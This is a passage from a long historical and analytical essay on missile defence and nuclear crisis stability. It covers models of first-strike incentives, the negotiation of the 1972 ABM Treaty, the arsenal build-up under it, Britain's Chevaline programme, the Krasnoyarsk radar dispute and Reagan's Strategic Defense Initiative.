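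The RAND comparisons depend on how the danger is measured, and O'Neill asked how that should be done. Subtracting one loss from the other, as the table does, makes a shield that stops 950 warheads look less dangerous than one that stops 200. Dividing one by the other makes them look equally dangerous, because the side that strikes first loses nothing in either case. O'Neill listed criteria that any sensible index should satisfy and justified his own index from axioms in game theory. He then applied it to a simple model of a nuclear exchange with a space-based shield, with and without submarines. In the model, defences tended to harm stability unless they were very large and striking first gave no advantage in attacking the other side's defences.

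At least one paper, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Crisis stability of space-based defenses*, found that space-based interceptors instead increase crisis stability when most of the weapons they defend are on submarines. The interceptors save more land-based missiles and aircraft from a first strike, so a country fares about as well striking second as striking first. This agrees with the example, in which a thin shield matters little once most warheads survive. The finding is weak support for a shield in a country that still relies on silos.

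All of these models involve only two countries. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* points out that the arsenals of Britain, France and China matter more as the American and Russian ones shrink. Peters (2026) argues in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* that mutual vulnerability no longer applies when three countries have comparable forces, because any two could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. His remedy for the United States includes missile defences. But a shield big enough to blunt an attack by Russia and China together would look very strong to either of them alone, and each would have to consider how much of its own retaliation the shield could stop.

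### Defending missiles or defending cities

The shield in the table protects cities but not missiles. A shield that protects only missiles has the opposite effect. In the example, 1,000 attacking warheads destroy 800 of the victim's, so each attacking warhead the shield stops saves an average of 0.8 warheads for retaliation. If the shield stops 150, the victim has 320 warheads left instead of 200, and the attacker's cities have no defense against them. The gain from striking first falls from 0.14 to 0.04.

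Missiles are also easier to defend than cities, because the defense can succeed even if some of them are lost. A shield that lets through one warhead in ten would still save most of the missiles in their silos, but it would not save a city from disaster.

The Nixon administration relied on this distinction in 1969, when it repurposed the radars and interceptors planned for a thin shield against China, using them mainly to protect missile silos, and named the new system Safeguard. According to the National Academies, the administration argued that Safeguard would not provoke a large Soviet response because it mainly defended strategic forces. Scientists who opposed Safeguard accepted that a system of this type might usefully defend silos. But they pointed out that Soviet missiles did not yet threaten the silos, that there were cheaper ways to protect them if the threat appeared, and that the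 whole system depended on a few fragile radars.

The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that defences able to guard only retaliatory forces should be relatively stabilising and that defences able to guard only cities would be destabilising. It thought a Soviet defence of cities alone was a real possibility. If the Soviet Union expanded its defences, it might well begin with ground-based interceptors like those around Moscow. Each group of interceptors could defend only a limited area, so Soviet leaders would have to choose between protecting cities, protecting silos and paying for both. If they protected only cities, they would be tempted in a crisis to launch their unprotected missiles before losing them.

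Defending silos helps less if the rival also has a shield, because the missiles saved must still get past it. Suppose both countries in the example build shields that cover missiles and cities alike, and each can stop 150 warheads. The victim's shield saves 120 warheads for retaliation, but the attacker's shield then stops 150. Retaliation falls from 200 arriving warheads to 170, and the gain from striking first rises slightly to 0.18, still far below the 0.61 for a shield over cities alone. If these shields could stop more warheads, the gain would peak at a little over 0.5, when each could stop about 800. Mobile missiles or harder silos would protect the retaliatory force without helping either side stop the other's retaliation.

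Very small shields over cities are also fairly harmless. If each side can stop ten warheads, the gain from striking first rises from 0.14 to 0.15. The same shield would stop an accidental launch of ten warheads, which in the example would otherwise destroy about a tenth of a country. Kent and Thaler thought some level of defence might handle accidents, unauthorised launches and attacks by third countries without undermining stability between the superpowers. But the first phase of the shield the United States was planning at the time seemed to exceed that level.

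### Nearly perfect shields, and the way to them

The Office of Technology Assessment sorted shields into four levels and asked how each would affect a crisis if both superpowers had it. First-level shields protect some silos. Second-level shields can protect either most silos or most city-dwellers, but not both. The office saw the most serious danger at this level, because both countries might find that striking first was the only way to ensure their own survival. Third-level shields reliably protect most silos but cannot save the cities if the rival aims all its missiles at them. Crises should then be quite safe, because retaliation would be devastating whoever went first. Fourth-level shields let few or no warheads through, so there is little reason to attack with missiles, although someone might still smuggle a bomb into a city.

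This agrees with the table that middling shields are the worst, but the danger ends sooner because the third-level shields protect missiles. The study offered these judgements as illustrations. It left out cost and feasibility, and gave no overall verdict on the ground that the effects on crisis stability were too complex to work out.

The political scientist Charles Glaser doubted that even the last level would be safe, arguing in "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad" (1984) that a world of perfect shields would be fragile. Suppose each side in the example can stop 1,000 warheads, and one side finds a way to get 100 through. It can now destroy 63 percent of the other country and suffer nothing in return. Without shields, another 100 warheads would add almost nothing to the destruction 1,000 could already cause. Countries with perfect shields would therefore have to watch for every small improvement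 in each other's weapons, and race to match or prevent it. Glaser also thought conventional war between the superpowers would become more likely once neither had to fear nuclear retaliation.

His first point is convincing, and it makes the table's last row less reassuring, since that reassurance holds only while the two sides' shields and arsenals stay exactly matched. His second point is harder to assess because it assumes that fear of nuclear war was keeping the superpowers from fighting a conventional one, which is plausible but hard to show.

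Even governments that wanted perfect shields would need time to build them. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the interim stage might be very unstable and last for many years, so a crisis could easily arise during it. Under the levels of defense it set out, governments would reduce the risk by defending missiles before cities. That would be politically awkward, because voters would be paying for a shield that protected missiles before it protected them.

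The shield itself may be an attractive target. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, said in 1985 that defences which could not survive an attack would be "tempting targets for a first strike". Space-based weapons could be especially dangerous if each side's satellites could be destroyed only by the other's, because whoever fired first could then keep a shield and leave the other without one. Kent and DeValk, O'Neill and the Office of Technology Assessment all treated this kind of vulnerability as dangerous, though they differed on much else.

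### Would any leader act on this arithmetic?

It is hard to imagine a president starting a nuclear war for a gain of 0.61 when the same table shows 39 percent of the president's own country destroyed. McGeorge Bundy believed that leaders regard even ten bombs on ten cities as an unthinkable disaster. If he was right, the difference between 39 percent and 100 percent should not tempt them. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives this objection some support, because Kennedy did not strike first even though the United States had a large nuclear advantage.

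The usual reply is that leaders would make this calculation only when they already believed war was coming. They would then be choosing between two disasters, and the smaller one might look like the responsible choice. This limits the argument to the rare crisis in which leaders put the chance of an attack at something like a third or a half. In ordinary times that chance is close to zero, so waiting carries almost no risk and the shield hardly matters. No government has faced such a crisis with a partially effective shield, so the evidence on how leaders would behave is indirect. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) modelled the lines of reasoning that could bring leaders to strike first, instead of inferring their decisions from the balance of forces.

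Supporters of missile defence have used the same fear to argue for building shields. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* held that fear and uncertainty replace calculation in an extreme crisis, and that the absence of defences is the root of the problem. This is reasonable for shields over missiles, because leaders who expect their missiles to survive are under less pressure to launch them quickly. A shield over cities does not assure leaders that their missiles will survive.

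A war could also begin without anyone deciding to start it. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) describes a crisis between the United States and a small nuclear state, neither of which would ever deliberately launch a nuclear war. But the longer the crisis lasts, the more likely it is to get out of control. Each government decides how long to hold out, and the first to back down loses. Powell compares this to an auction in which both bidders pay the loser's bid, because both governments run the risk until one backs down.

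In this model, a government's resolve is the largest risk of nuclear attack it would accept in order to win. Resolve equals (w + s)/(w + d), where w is the value of winning, s is the loss from backing down and d is the loss from a nuclear attack. A shield that stops a share e of an attack reduces d to (1 − e)d. Suppose w and s are both 1 and d is 19. Without a shield, the United States would accept a risk of up to 10 percent. With a shield that stops half of an attack, it would accept up to 19 percent, and with one that stops 80 percent, up to 42 percent.

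The small state is usually more determined than the United States when its regime's survival is at stake. If both governments know this, the United States backs down and there is no crisis. A moderately good shield makes the United States bolder and the small state somewhat readier to back down, but it also makes it less clear which is more determined. The United States intervenes more often and accepts more risk before backing down, so a confrontation is more likely to get out of control. In Powell's calculations, the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States rises with the shield's effectiveness and falls below its original level only when the shield is nearly perfect. The chance that a weapon gets through also rises at first. The reported design goal for the American system was 95 percent effectiveness against a small attack. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, expected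 80 to 90 percent on the test range and much less in real use.

American leaders in this model know exactly how good their shield is, and they take more risk because it reduces what they stand to lose. They are better off on balance by their own standards, since they win more often, but their country also faces a greater chance of a nuclear strike.

Powell's curves come from parameter values he chose to illustrate the model, so their general shape is more reliable than any particular percentage. The governments in his model cannot slow a crisis or make it safer while it continues, and we can learn little from it about a confrontation between superpowers with thousands of warheads each. But the model fits some of what historians know about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell cites, concluded that senior officials thought nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded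 decision by either side, and that they accepted some of that risk and used it to influence the Soviet Union.

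## Did Washington and Moscow sign because they believed the argument?

In June 1967, five years before the treaty, President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. He brought McNamara to explain over lunch why both countries should limit their missile shields. Kosygin was not persuaded. *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, a State Department summary by Read, reports that Kosygin said the real cause of tension was the growth of offensive weapons "beyond reason". He was also shocked that McNamara had argued in a speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and complained that the Americans were taking a commercial approach to the problem. The National Security Archive describes him as "bemused" by the talk.

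*Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) sums up the Soviet view of those years as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral". Nazarkin, who later led the Soviet delegation at arms talks with the United States, also quotes a fellow diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, who saw self-interest in the Soviet position. The Soviet Union was making progress with missile defence, while the United States had a huge lead in offensive weapons, so a deal limiting only missile defence would have left the Soviets behind. Johnson and McNamara insisted that they wanted to limit both offensive weapons and missile defence, but Kosygin saw little prospect of progress while the Vietnam War continued.

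Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that Johnson, who was already paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes, wanted to avoid an expensive and unpopular race in missile defences. But he feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States held back alone. A treaty would let him save the money without appearing to fall behind.

### What Kissinger told Nixon

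Nixon took office in January 1969, and on 23 May Kissinger sent him *Analysis of Strategic Arms Limitation Proposals*, an assessment of several possible arms agreements. Kissinger (1969) judged that a ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest" because it would make Soviet retaliation deadlier. McNamara, by contrast, had worried that a shield would weaken that retaliation.

His staff attached estimates for a nuclear war in 1978. These are some of them:

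| Agreement | US deaths if the US strikes first (millions) | US lives saved by striking first instead of second (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 32 |
| Limits on offence, MIRVs allowed, 500 interceptors each | 95 | 31 |
| Limits on offence, MIRVs allowed, no interceptors | 111 | 18 |
| Limits on offence, no MIRVs, no interceptors | 130 | 5 |

The staff used the last column to measure crisis stability. They considered the balance unstable if either side could save more than 20 to 30 million of its own people by striking first. By that test, the balance was unstable with no agreement or if each country kept 500 interceptors, but stable under both versions of an ABM ban. The figures therefore supported a ban, but Kissinger listed the same effect as a drawback, warning that nearly all the agreements would "reduce any advantage we might gain by striking first".

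Kissinger thought the damage the Soviets could do in retaliation would probably affect an American president's resolve in a crisis. As in Powell's model, a leader with less to lose would hold out longer. He did not suggest that the United States should attack. He accepted McNamara's account of how a shield affects the rival's retaliation, but disagreed about whether the United States should want that effect.

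Kissinger called his judgements "very tentative" and noted a flaw in the comparison. The analysts had used intelligence projections that were several months old for a world without an agreement, but had assumed the worst that the Soviets could build within the limits for a world with one. Some of the increase in Soviet retaliation therefore came from the assumptions. Kissinger thought some of the increase might still be real, because governments might build up to whatever ceiling they had agreed, much as people in wartime buy their full ration even if they don't need it.

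By these estimates, an agreement would also save the United States little money. American strategic forces would cost an average of $15.85 billion a year without an agreement and about $14.7 billion with one, a saving of some 7 percent. The Soviet Union would save more, but only if it had been planning a large missile defense.

### A shield that Congress would not buy

In March 1969 the administration proposed to build Safeguard at 12 sites. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, were enthusiastic. According to Maurer, they believed that American computers, electronics and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better shield than anything the Soviets could build. In August the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. His vote saved the programme, which Nixon and Kissinger regarded as a bargaining chip.

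After that fight, Laird and Packard doubted that Congress would pay for all 12 sites any time soon, so they began to support a strict agreement that would limit the Soviet Union to whatever Congress would let the United States build. William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, who led the American negotiators, already wanted strict limits because they thought shields were destabilising. Both camps could therefore support the same proposal, even though Laird and Packard hoped to build a large shield later.

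The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In April 1970 the Americans offered, among other options, to limit each country's missile defenses to its capital. Their reasons are still unclear. The National Security Archive suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, because they thought the Soviets wanted a somewhat larger system, and that a refusal would have helped them ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. Instead the Soviet delegation showed interest, and Laird worried that the news would leak and weaken support for Safeguard in Congress.

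The offer suited the Soviets, who were already building a defence around Moscow. It was awkward for the Americans, who were preparing to defend missile fields in North Dakota and Montana with the Safeguard system and had no site at Washington. In January 1971 two members of Kissinger's staff, Wayne Smith and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, reported an estimate that four Safeguard sites would save "only about 10 Minutemen more than no defense at all" against the worst threat expected in 1979. They still recommended continuing with Safeguard, to influence the Soviet position at the talks.

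Nixon then had to reconcile his request that Congress fund as many as four sites with his negotiators' offer to give them all up. In March 1971 he told the delegation to propose that the United States defend four missile fields and the Soviet Union only Moscow. He knew his negotiators thought the offer had no chance, but he hoped it would make the Soviets worry that Safeguard might grow into a defence of the whole country. When Gerard Smith's team presented it, a Soviet deputy minister, Petr Pleshakov, questioned them sharply but good-naturedly, and the Soviets asked why the Americans would not stick with their own earlier proposal. By the end of the summer the American demand had fallen to three sites against one, and then to two against one.

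Safeguard gave the United States some leverage because it could worry Soviet planners, even though it would have saved only ten missiles. Harold Brown, then a member of the American delegation, thought the Soviets' main tactical aim was to limit Safeguard. Wayne Smith (1971) passed this view on to Kissinger in *Harold Brown on SALT*, along with Brown's guess that the Soviets would probably accept two Safeguard sites if the Americans pressed them.

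Meanwhile Kissinger was negotiating secretly with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. As a result of these talks, Nixon announced on 20 May 1971 that the two countries would work out an ABM agreement, together with some limits on offensive weapons, and leave a comprehensive treaty for later. Nixon and Kissinger cared a lot about who got the credit. When the official negotiators came close to discussing a similar deal earlier that month, Kissinger told Dobrynin that Nixon would take it as "a personal affront".

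In August, Kissinger admitted to Brown that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He said he was insisting on them because the administration had already asked Congress for the money and because the demand put pressure on the Soviets. He claimed not to understand how the United States had come to accept the idea of defending only capitals.

Theories of stability had little influence on the treaty's final numbers. In April 1972, on a flight back to Helsinki after the two delegations had gone skiing in Lapland, Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, discussed with two Soviet officials an arrangement in which each country would defend its capital and one missile field. About a week later, Brezhnev presented the idea to Kissinger in Moscow as an American proposal. Kissinger was irritated but accepted the two sites.

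### Banning weapons that did not exist

The stability argument had more influence on the treaty's rules for future weapons. In the summer of 1971, American officials disagreed about whether to restrict lasers and other devices that might one day replace interceptor missiles. Gerard Smith urged Nixon to support a ban to prevent a later arms race. Ronald Spiers, who ran the State Department's bureau for political and military affairs, argued that limiting one type of ABM system while leaving others unrestricted would intensify the competition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed restrictions, but Packard supported them, and the National Security Archive thinks his support may have been decisive.

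In August Nixon told the delegation to seek the ban on space-based and other mobile systems that became part of Article V. He also wanted to stop both countries from deploying new kinds of fixed land-based systems, but not from researching them, because his administration was interested in lasers. He told the negotiators to avoid discussing the subject in detail so that the Soviets would not notice this interest.

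The Soviets were reluctant at first. One of their negotiators, Aleksandr Shchukin, objected that no serious treaty had ever prohibited something unknown, and asked why the two governments should rule out a new technology that did the same job more cheaply. In January 1972 his delegation accepted the American position, on condition that it appear in a jointly agreed interpretation and not in the treaty.

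### What the Soviet leaders had concluded

By then Soviet thinking had changed a good deal since Glassboro. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, traces the change using work by the historian David Holloway. By October 1967, a Soviet scientific committee had ended Avrora, a national missile defence project, after concluding that it was technically infeasible. After the first round of SALT, Soviet leaders decided that they had no current prospect of building a large shield that worked, so they preferred an agreement that would constrain the American one as well.

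In August 1970 CIA analysts reported that the Soviets had greatly reduced their plans for defending Moscow. The analysts thought the Soviets had probably recognised that a determined attacker could saturate the system or exhaust its interceptors.

Believing that a shield will not work is different from believing that a working shield would be dangerous, because a government that held only the first belief would still want a shield if its engineers found a way to build one. Some evidence suggests that Soviet officials had also come to hold the second belief. During the first round of talks, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said he was concerned that ABM systems were destabilising. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed a leading missile research institute, later recalled telling Brezhnev that only a guaranteed retaliatory strike would deter aggression and keep the peace. According to Cameron,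 this view eventually prevailed, and the Soviets built much harder silos for the missiles they deployed from 1974. Nazarkin also says that American reasoning reached Soviet leaders "in the long run".

The Soviet delegation proposed the treaty's central promise in November 1971, when Shchukin suggested that the agreement explicitly rule out defending the territory of either country. Gerard Smith told Kissinger that this was evidence that Moscow accepted the "theory of mutual deterrence". But a few days earlier, his own delegation had said that the Soviets might have proposed a broad promise to counter the detailed limits the Americans sought on radars and future weapons.

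Other evidence suggests that the Soviet conversion was incomplete. Cameron finds that during SALT the Soviet Union did not describe its nuclear posture or arms control policy in terms of strategic stability. It also wanted to keep its defence of Moscow. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gerard Smith asked Kissinger whether Dobrynin had shown any interest in banning ABM systems altogether, and Kissinger said no.

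In April 1970, while arguing for a ban on producing MIRVs, Semenov himself made a remark that is hard to reconcile with the theory. He denied that MIRVs would strengthen deterrence. *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* records his point that early-warning systems were improving, so missile silos might already be empty when an attack arrived. A country that launches on warning can retaliate without hardening its silos, but its leaders would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real, a decision that advocates of crisis stability wanted to spare them.

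According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet leaders recognised that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe but supported preparations to fight one. They could accept that both countries were vulnerable without thinking this was good. Overall, there is much stronger evidence that they had given up on their own missile shield and feared the American one than that they had adopted McNamara's theory.

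### The historians' dispute

For a long time most historians thought the superpowers had limited their weapons because they shared an interest in stability. Cameron names Garthoff among the writers associated with this view. Garthoff knew the negotiations firsthand and had drafted some of the treaty's language. But he worked with Gerard Smith and others who did believe in mutual vulnerability, and their beliefs are a poor guide to what Nixon, Kissinger or Laird believed.

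More recent historians, including Brendan Green and John Maurer, see the talks as a continuation of the competition. They argue that the United States wanted to limit Soviet advantages, especially in numbers of missiles, while keeping its own lead in technology. The treatment of MIRVs is good evidence for this, because a government that cared mainly about crisis stability would have tried hard to limit them. The Interim Agreement, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed together with the ABM Treaty, capped missile launchers but not MIRVs. The United States had deployed its first MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviets did not deploy any on land-based missiles until 1974.

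Maurer also finds signs of competition in the ABM Treaty itself. Laird and Packard wanted to keep an ABM site and the right to test interceptors, even though a complete ban would have made Soviet cheating easier to detect. Officials in the Pentagon and on Kissinger's staff insisted on a withdrawal clause, which the Soviet delegates thought unnecessary. *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from May 1972, said that if Soviet missiles threatened American retaliatory forces, the United States could leave the treaty having lost nothing and gained time to develop better defences for its missile silos.

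But the people who wanted an American advantage, through a large shield or at least more sites than the Soviets had, got a treaty that set equal and very low limits. Opposition in Congress explains this better than competition with Moscow does. Cameron calls Nixon a "private skeptic" of stability through mutual vulnerability, and notes that he did not use the language of strategic stability in his speeches about SALT. Nixon limited missile defence partly because he could not get the votes to build much of it.

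The stability argument still mattered, because it was one reason Congress resisted Safeguard. The National Security Archive attributes the system's weak support to worries about the arms race, distrust of the military-industrial complex and doubts that it would work. McNamara's reasoning may therefore have shaped the treaty more through the senators who opposed Safeguard than through the president who signed the treaty, although it is hard to say how many of those senators would have voted differently without the argument.

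Nixon and Kissinger also had aims that had little to do with missile defence. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes SALT as part of a wider strategy to give Soviet leaders a stake in peaceful relations with the United States. An agreement would also help Nixon in an election year, when he needed something to offset the slow American withdrawal from Vietnam. It also gave him a way to press for limits on Soviet missiles. Shortly before the signing, Gerard Smith formally warned that the United States might leave the ABM Treaty if the two countries did not agree on fuller offensive limits within five years.

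### What a treaty needs from its signatories

These motives were enough to produce a treaty because each government compared it with what would probably happen without one. Laird would have liked only the United States to have a shield, but he feared that the Soviet shield would grow while Congress refused to fund the American one. Soviet leaders feared an American shield built with better electronics, while their own engineers could not make a national system work. So both governments could prefer equal limits, even if neither thought its own people's vulnerability was desirable.

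The resulting limits worked the same way whatever the motives behind them. An American planner in 1973 could count on his missiles reaching most Soviet cities whether Brezhnev had accepted McNamara's theory or had just given up on Avrora. Because either side could have signed without believing the theory, the signatures are weak evidence that it was correct.

Motives matter more for how long such an agreement lasts. Someone who thinks shields are inherently dangerous has reason to keep the limits even when technology improves, but someone who accepted the limits because Congress would not pay for a shield, or because the interceptors did not work, has reason to reconsider once either changes. Maurer argues that the treaty succeeded because it gave the two American camps what they wanted at different times. Smith and Rogers got limits at once, while Laird and Packard kept the chance to build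 a better shield later. A later withdrawal would be consistent with the bargain Laird and Packard had made.

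## What happened while the treaty was in force, from 1972 to 2002?

Between 1972 and 1985, the number of warheads and bombs that the superpowers could deliver against each other roughly doubled. Yet if missile shields drive arms races, two governments that give up shields should build fewer offensive weapons than they otherwise would have, and the two governments promised something like this in the treaty's preamble.

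The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, published estimates for each year. The American figures below come from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, and the Soviet figures come from a later edition, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996* (1997).

| | End of 1972 | End of 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles and bombers | 2,167 | 1,965 |
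| American warheads and bombs | 7,873 | 11,974 |
| Soviet warheads and bombs | 2,550 | 9,997 |

MIRVs account for most of the growth. The United States had 656 missiles on submarines throughout the 1970s, but the number of warheads they carried rose from 656 at the end of 1970 to 5,120 at the end of 1978. Submarine missiles supplied 3,376 of the 4,101 warheads that the United States added between 1972 and 1985, although it had eight fewer of these missiles in 1985 than in 1972. Norris and Cochran list 150 Soviet SS-17 missiles with up to four warheads each, 308 SS-18s with up to ten and 360 SS-19s with up to six. Fully loaded, those 818 missiles would have carried 5,840 warheads.

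The Soviet figures assume full loads, which was probably not always true. The Pentagon's published counts are lower for both countries but show the same trend. American warheads rose from 5,700 in mid-1972 to 9,000 at the start of 1981, and Soviet warheads rose from 2,500 to 7,000.

The totals fell as the Cold War ended. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, which uses a broader count of the whole strategic stockpile, gives 14,044 American strategic warheads in 1985 and 8,634 in 2002. Russia had roughly 5,000 strategic warheads deployed in 2002, about twice the Soviet number thirty years earlier. Norris and Kristensen's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which includes short-range weapons and warheads in storage, gives 2002 totals of 10,475 for the United States and 19,000 for Russia.

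### Why the warheads multiplied

The need to retaliate cannot explain these numbers. McNamara had thought that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy half of Soviet industry, and from 1974 the treaty allowed the Soviet Union at most 100 interceptors. American submarine warheads were much smaller than a megaton, but the United States had several thousand of them, far more than it needed to get past 100 interceptors.

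Part of the explanation is that the programmes were already under way. The US Navy designed its Poseidon missile partly to overwhelm a Soviet shield and sent the first ones to sea in March 1971. It kept installing them for years after the treaty had ruled out that shield, eventually putting them on 31 submarines. The Interim Agreement also capped launchers but not MIRVs, so a government that wanted more warheads had to put more on each missile.

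Both countries also wanted to be able to destroy missiles in their silos, which takes many accurate warheads. Cameron notes that the Soviet Union struggled to make its MIRVs accurate enough for this, although the Americans did not know it. The Soviets had more to lose from such an attack because, by American estimates for 1980, they kept 75 percent of their strategic warheads on land-based missiles, compared with 24 percent for the United States.

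So the treaty did not curb the offensive race in the way its preamble suggested. Many planners wanted more weapons than they needed to retaliate, while the argument for the treaty assumed that they mainly wanted enough to retaliate and would be satisfied once nothing threatened that ability. But MIRVs strengthened the crisis argument against shields, because they made a first strike against silos more effective.

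Supporters of the treaty reply that the build-up would have been larger without it. Nobody can test that directly, but some officials described what they would have done. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary and a critic of the treaty, wrote in 1985 that even a probable Soviet territorial defence would require the United States to increase its offensive forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, gave the same warning about an American missile defence. Both men had an interest in sounding determined, so their statements are weaker evidence than money a government spent on getting past a missile defence.

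### Britain's answer to Moscow's interceptors

Britain spent that money. Its nuclear force was four submarines, each carrying 16 Polaris missiles, and it could count on having only one submarine at sea. Each missile carried three warheads that fell close together, so a single large nuclear interceptor might destroy all three. British planners thought their deterrent depended on being able to destroy Moscow, a standard known as the Moscow criterion. The Soviet Union had 64 interceptor launchers around the city in the 1970s, well within the treaty's limits.

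Britain responded with a secret programme called Chevaline. Engineers removed one of the three warheads to make room for a manoeuvring carrier with decoys, and hardened the remaining two against the radiation from nuclear interceptors. The change shortened the missile's range, which gave the submarines less ocean to hide in. Governments of both parties kept the programme from Parliament until January 1980, when the defence secretary, Francis Pym, announced that it would cost about £1 billion. That was several times the original estimate, and nearly £16 million for each launcher around Moscow. Chevaline entered service in 1982.

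Chevaline is good evidence that even a small shield can provoke an expensive response. Britain paid for it when it was short of money, and ended up with fewer warheads on each missile. The treaty's ceiling was useful to Britain because British designers knew their missiles would face at most 100 interceptors, and could plan to get past them with decoys. If the Soviet shield had been free to grow, Britain might have needed a different missile or a larger fleet.

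Chevaline is limited evidence about the superpowers, though, because an arsenal of thousands of warheads could overwhelm 64 interceptors without special effort. Chevaline also had supporters who wanted to keep Britain's warhead laboratory at Aldermaston in work.

### How each side checked the other

Each government used satellites, radars and listening posts to follow the other's missile tests. They took their suspicions to the Standing Consultative Commission, which met privately in Geneva, normally twice a year.

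In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence noticed that the Soviets were switching on a radar from the SA-5, an anti-aircraft system, during ballistic missile tests. If engineers were learning to track missiles with it, they were violating the treaty's ban on testing air defences in an ABM role. The Americans complained in the commission early in 1975, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviets also complained, about shelters that American crews had put over missile silos while working on them, because the shelters hid the work from satellites. The Americans said the shelters were protection from the weather, and later made them smaller. In 1978 the commission agreed on a fuller definition of testing "in an ABM mode".

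These disputes were fairly easy to settle because neither government gave up much by changing its behaviour, but a dispute over a half-built radar was much harder to settle.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In the summer of 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar that had been under construction for some years near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The site was about 750 km from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and the radar faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. Under Article VI, a new early-warning radar had to be on the edge of the country and face outward.

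The Americans brought up the radar in the commission that autumn. The Soviets replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. American analysts did not believe this, because the radar closely resembled a known early-warning radar at Pechora, in northern Russia. It also pointed in a poor direction for tracking satellites, but a good one for closing a gap in Soviet warning of missiles fired from submarines in the Pacific. From 1985 the Reagan administration called the radar a plain violation of the treaty. The Soviets in turn accused the United States of violating it by rebuilding early-warning radars outside American territory, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England.

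In September 1987 Soviet officials let three members of Congress visit the radar site with their advisers and a journalist. The visitors found shoddy, unfinished buildings and doubted that the radar could guide interceptors. The next month the Soviet Union halted construction. It then tried to trade the radar for concessions on Thule and Fylingdales. The United States said it would not sign a treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone.

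In September 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised to dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October he told the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, that the radar had violated the ABM Treaty and that the leadership had taken a long time to learn the whole truth about it. Demolition began the following year. The military had chosen the site to save money, because a legal one in the far north would have meant building on permafrost at much greater cost.

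Satellites missed the early stages of the work but found the radar years before it could operate, and it never went into operation. One radar could not have defended the whole country. To break out of the treaty, the Soviet Union would have needed more radars and many interceptors, which would have taken years to build in view of American satellites. The United States would have had enough warning to respond to this type of breakout.

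Correcting the violation took much longer than detecting it. Six years passed between the photograph and the admission, and Moscow gave way only after a new leadership wanted better relations with Washington. It was also harder to judge whether smaller equipment broke the treaty. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* mentions a Soviet interceptor project whose relocatable radar, known to the Americans as Flat Twin, also led to accusations of cheating. A government that could make such radars in factories and store them might be able to set up a missile shield with much less warning.

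### Reagan's shield

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a research programme intended to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Reagan disliked depending on a threat to kill millions of people, and asked whether it would be better to save lives than to avenge them. Brennan had made much the same objection in 1969. But Reagan conceded in the same speech that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like preparation for aggression.

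In a speech in February 1985, Paul Nitze set two tests for a missile shield. It must be able to survive an attack on itself, and it must be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the shield must cost less than adding the weapons to overcome it. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, says Nitze had serious doubts about the Soviet leaders.

This second test is a version of McNamara's cost-exchange ratio. The word "margin" matters because the first layer of a shield might cost less than the weapons needed to overcome it, even if every later layer cost more. Passing the test would not guarantee peace, since McNamara had assumed that a government would restore its ability to retaliate whatever the price.

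Reagan adopted the tests as official policy in 1985. No national shield ever passed them, and in 1993 the Clinton administration closed SDI and gave its work to a new office. By then the United States had spent about $30 billion on the program.

### A new reading of the treaty

SDI's engineers wanted to test sensors and weapons in space, but Article V banned the development and testing of space-based ABM systems. In October 1985 the administration announced a "broad interpretation", under which the ban applied only to the kinds of technology that existed in 1972. Under this reading, the United States could test newer devices in space but not deploy them.

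In *Weighing the Evidence*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Holmes and Weinrod (1987) listed what this would make possible. A satellite could track a real missile during its boost phase instead of only observing objects in orbit, and a space-based rocket could intercept a strategic missile. Their main legal argument was that the negotiators would not have needed a separate agreed statement about systems based on "other physical principles" if Article V already covered them.

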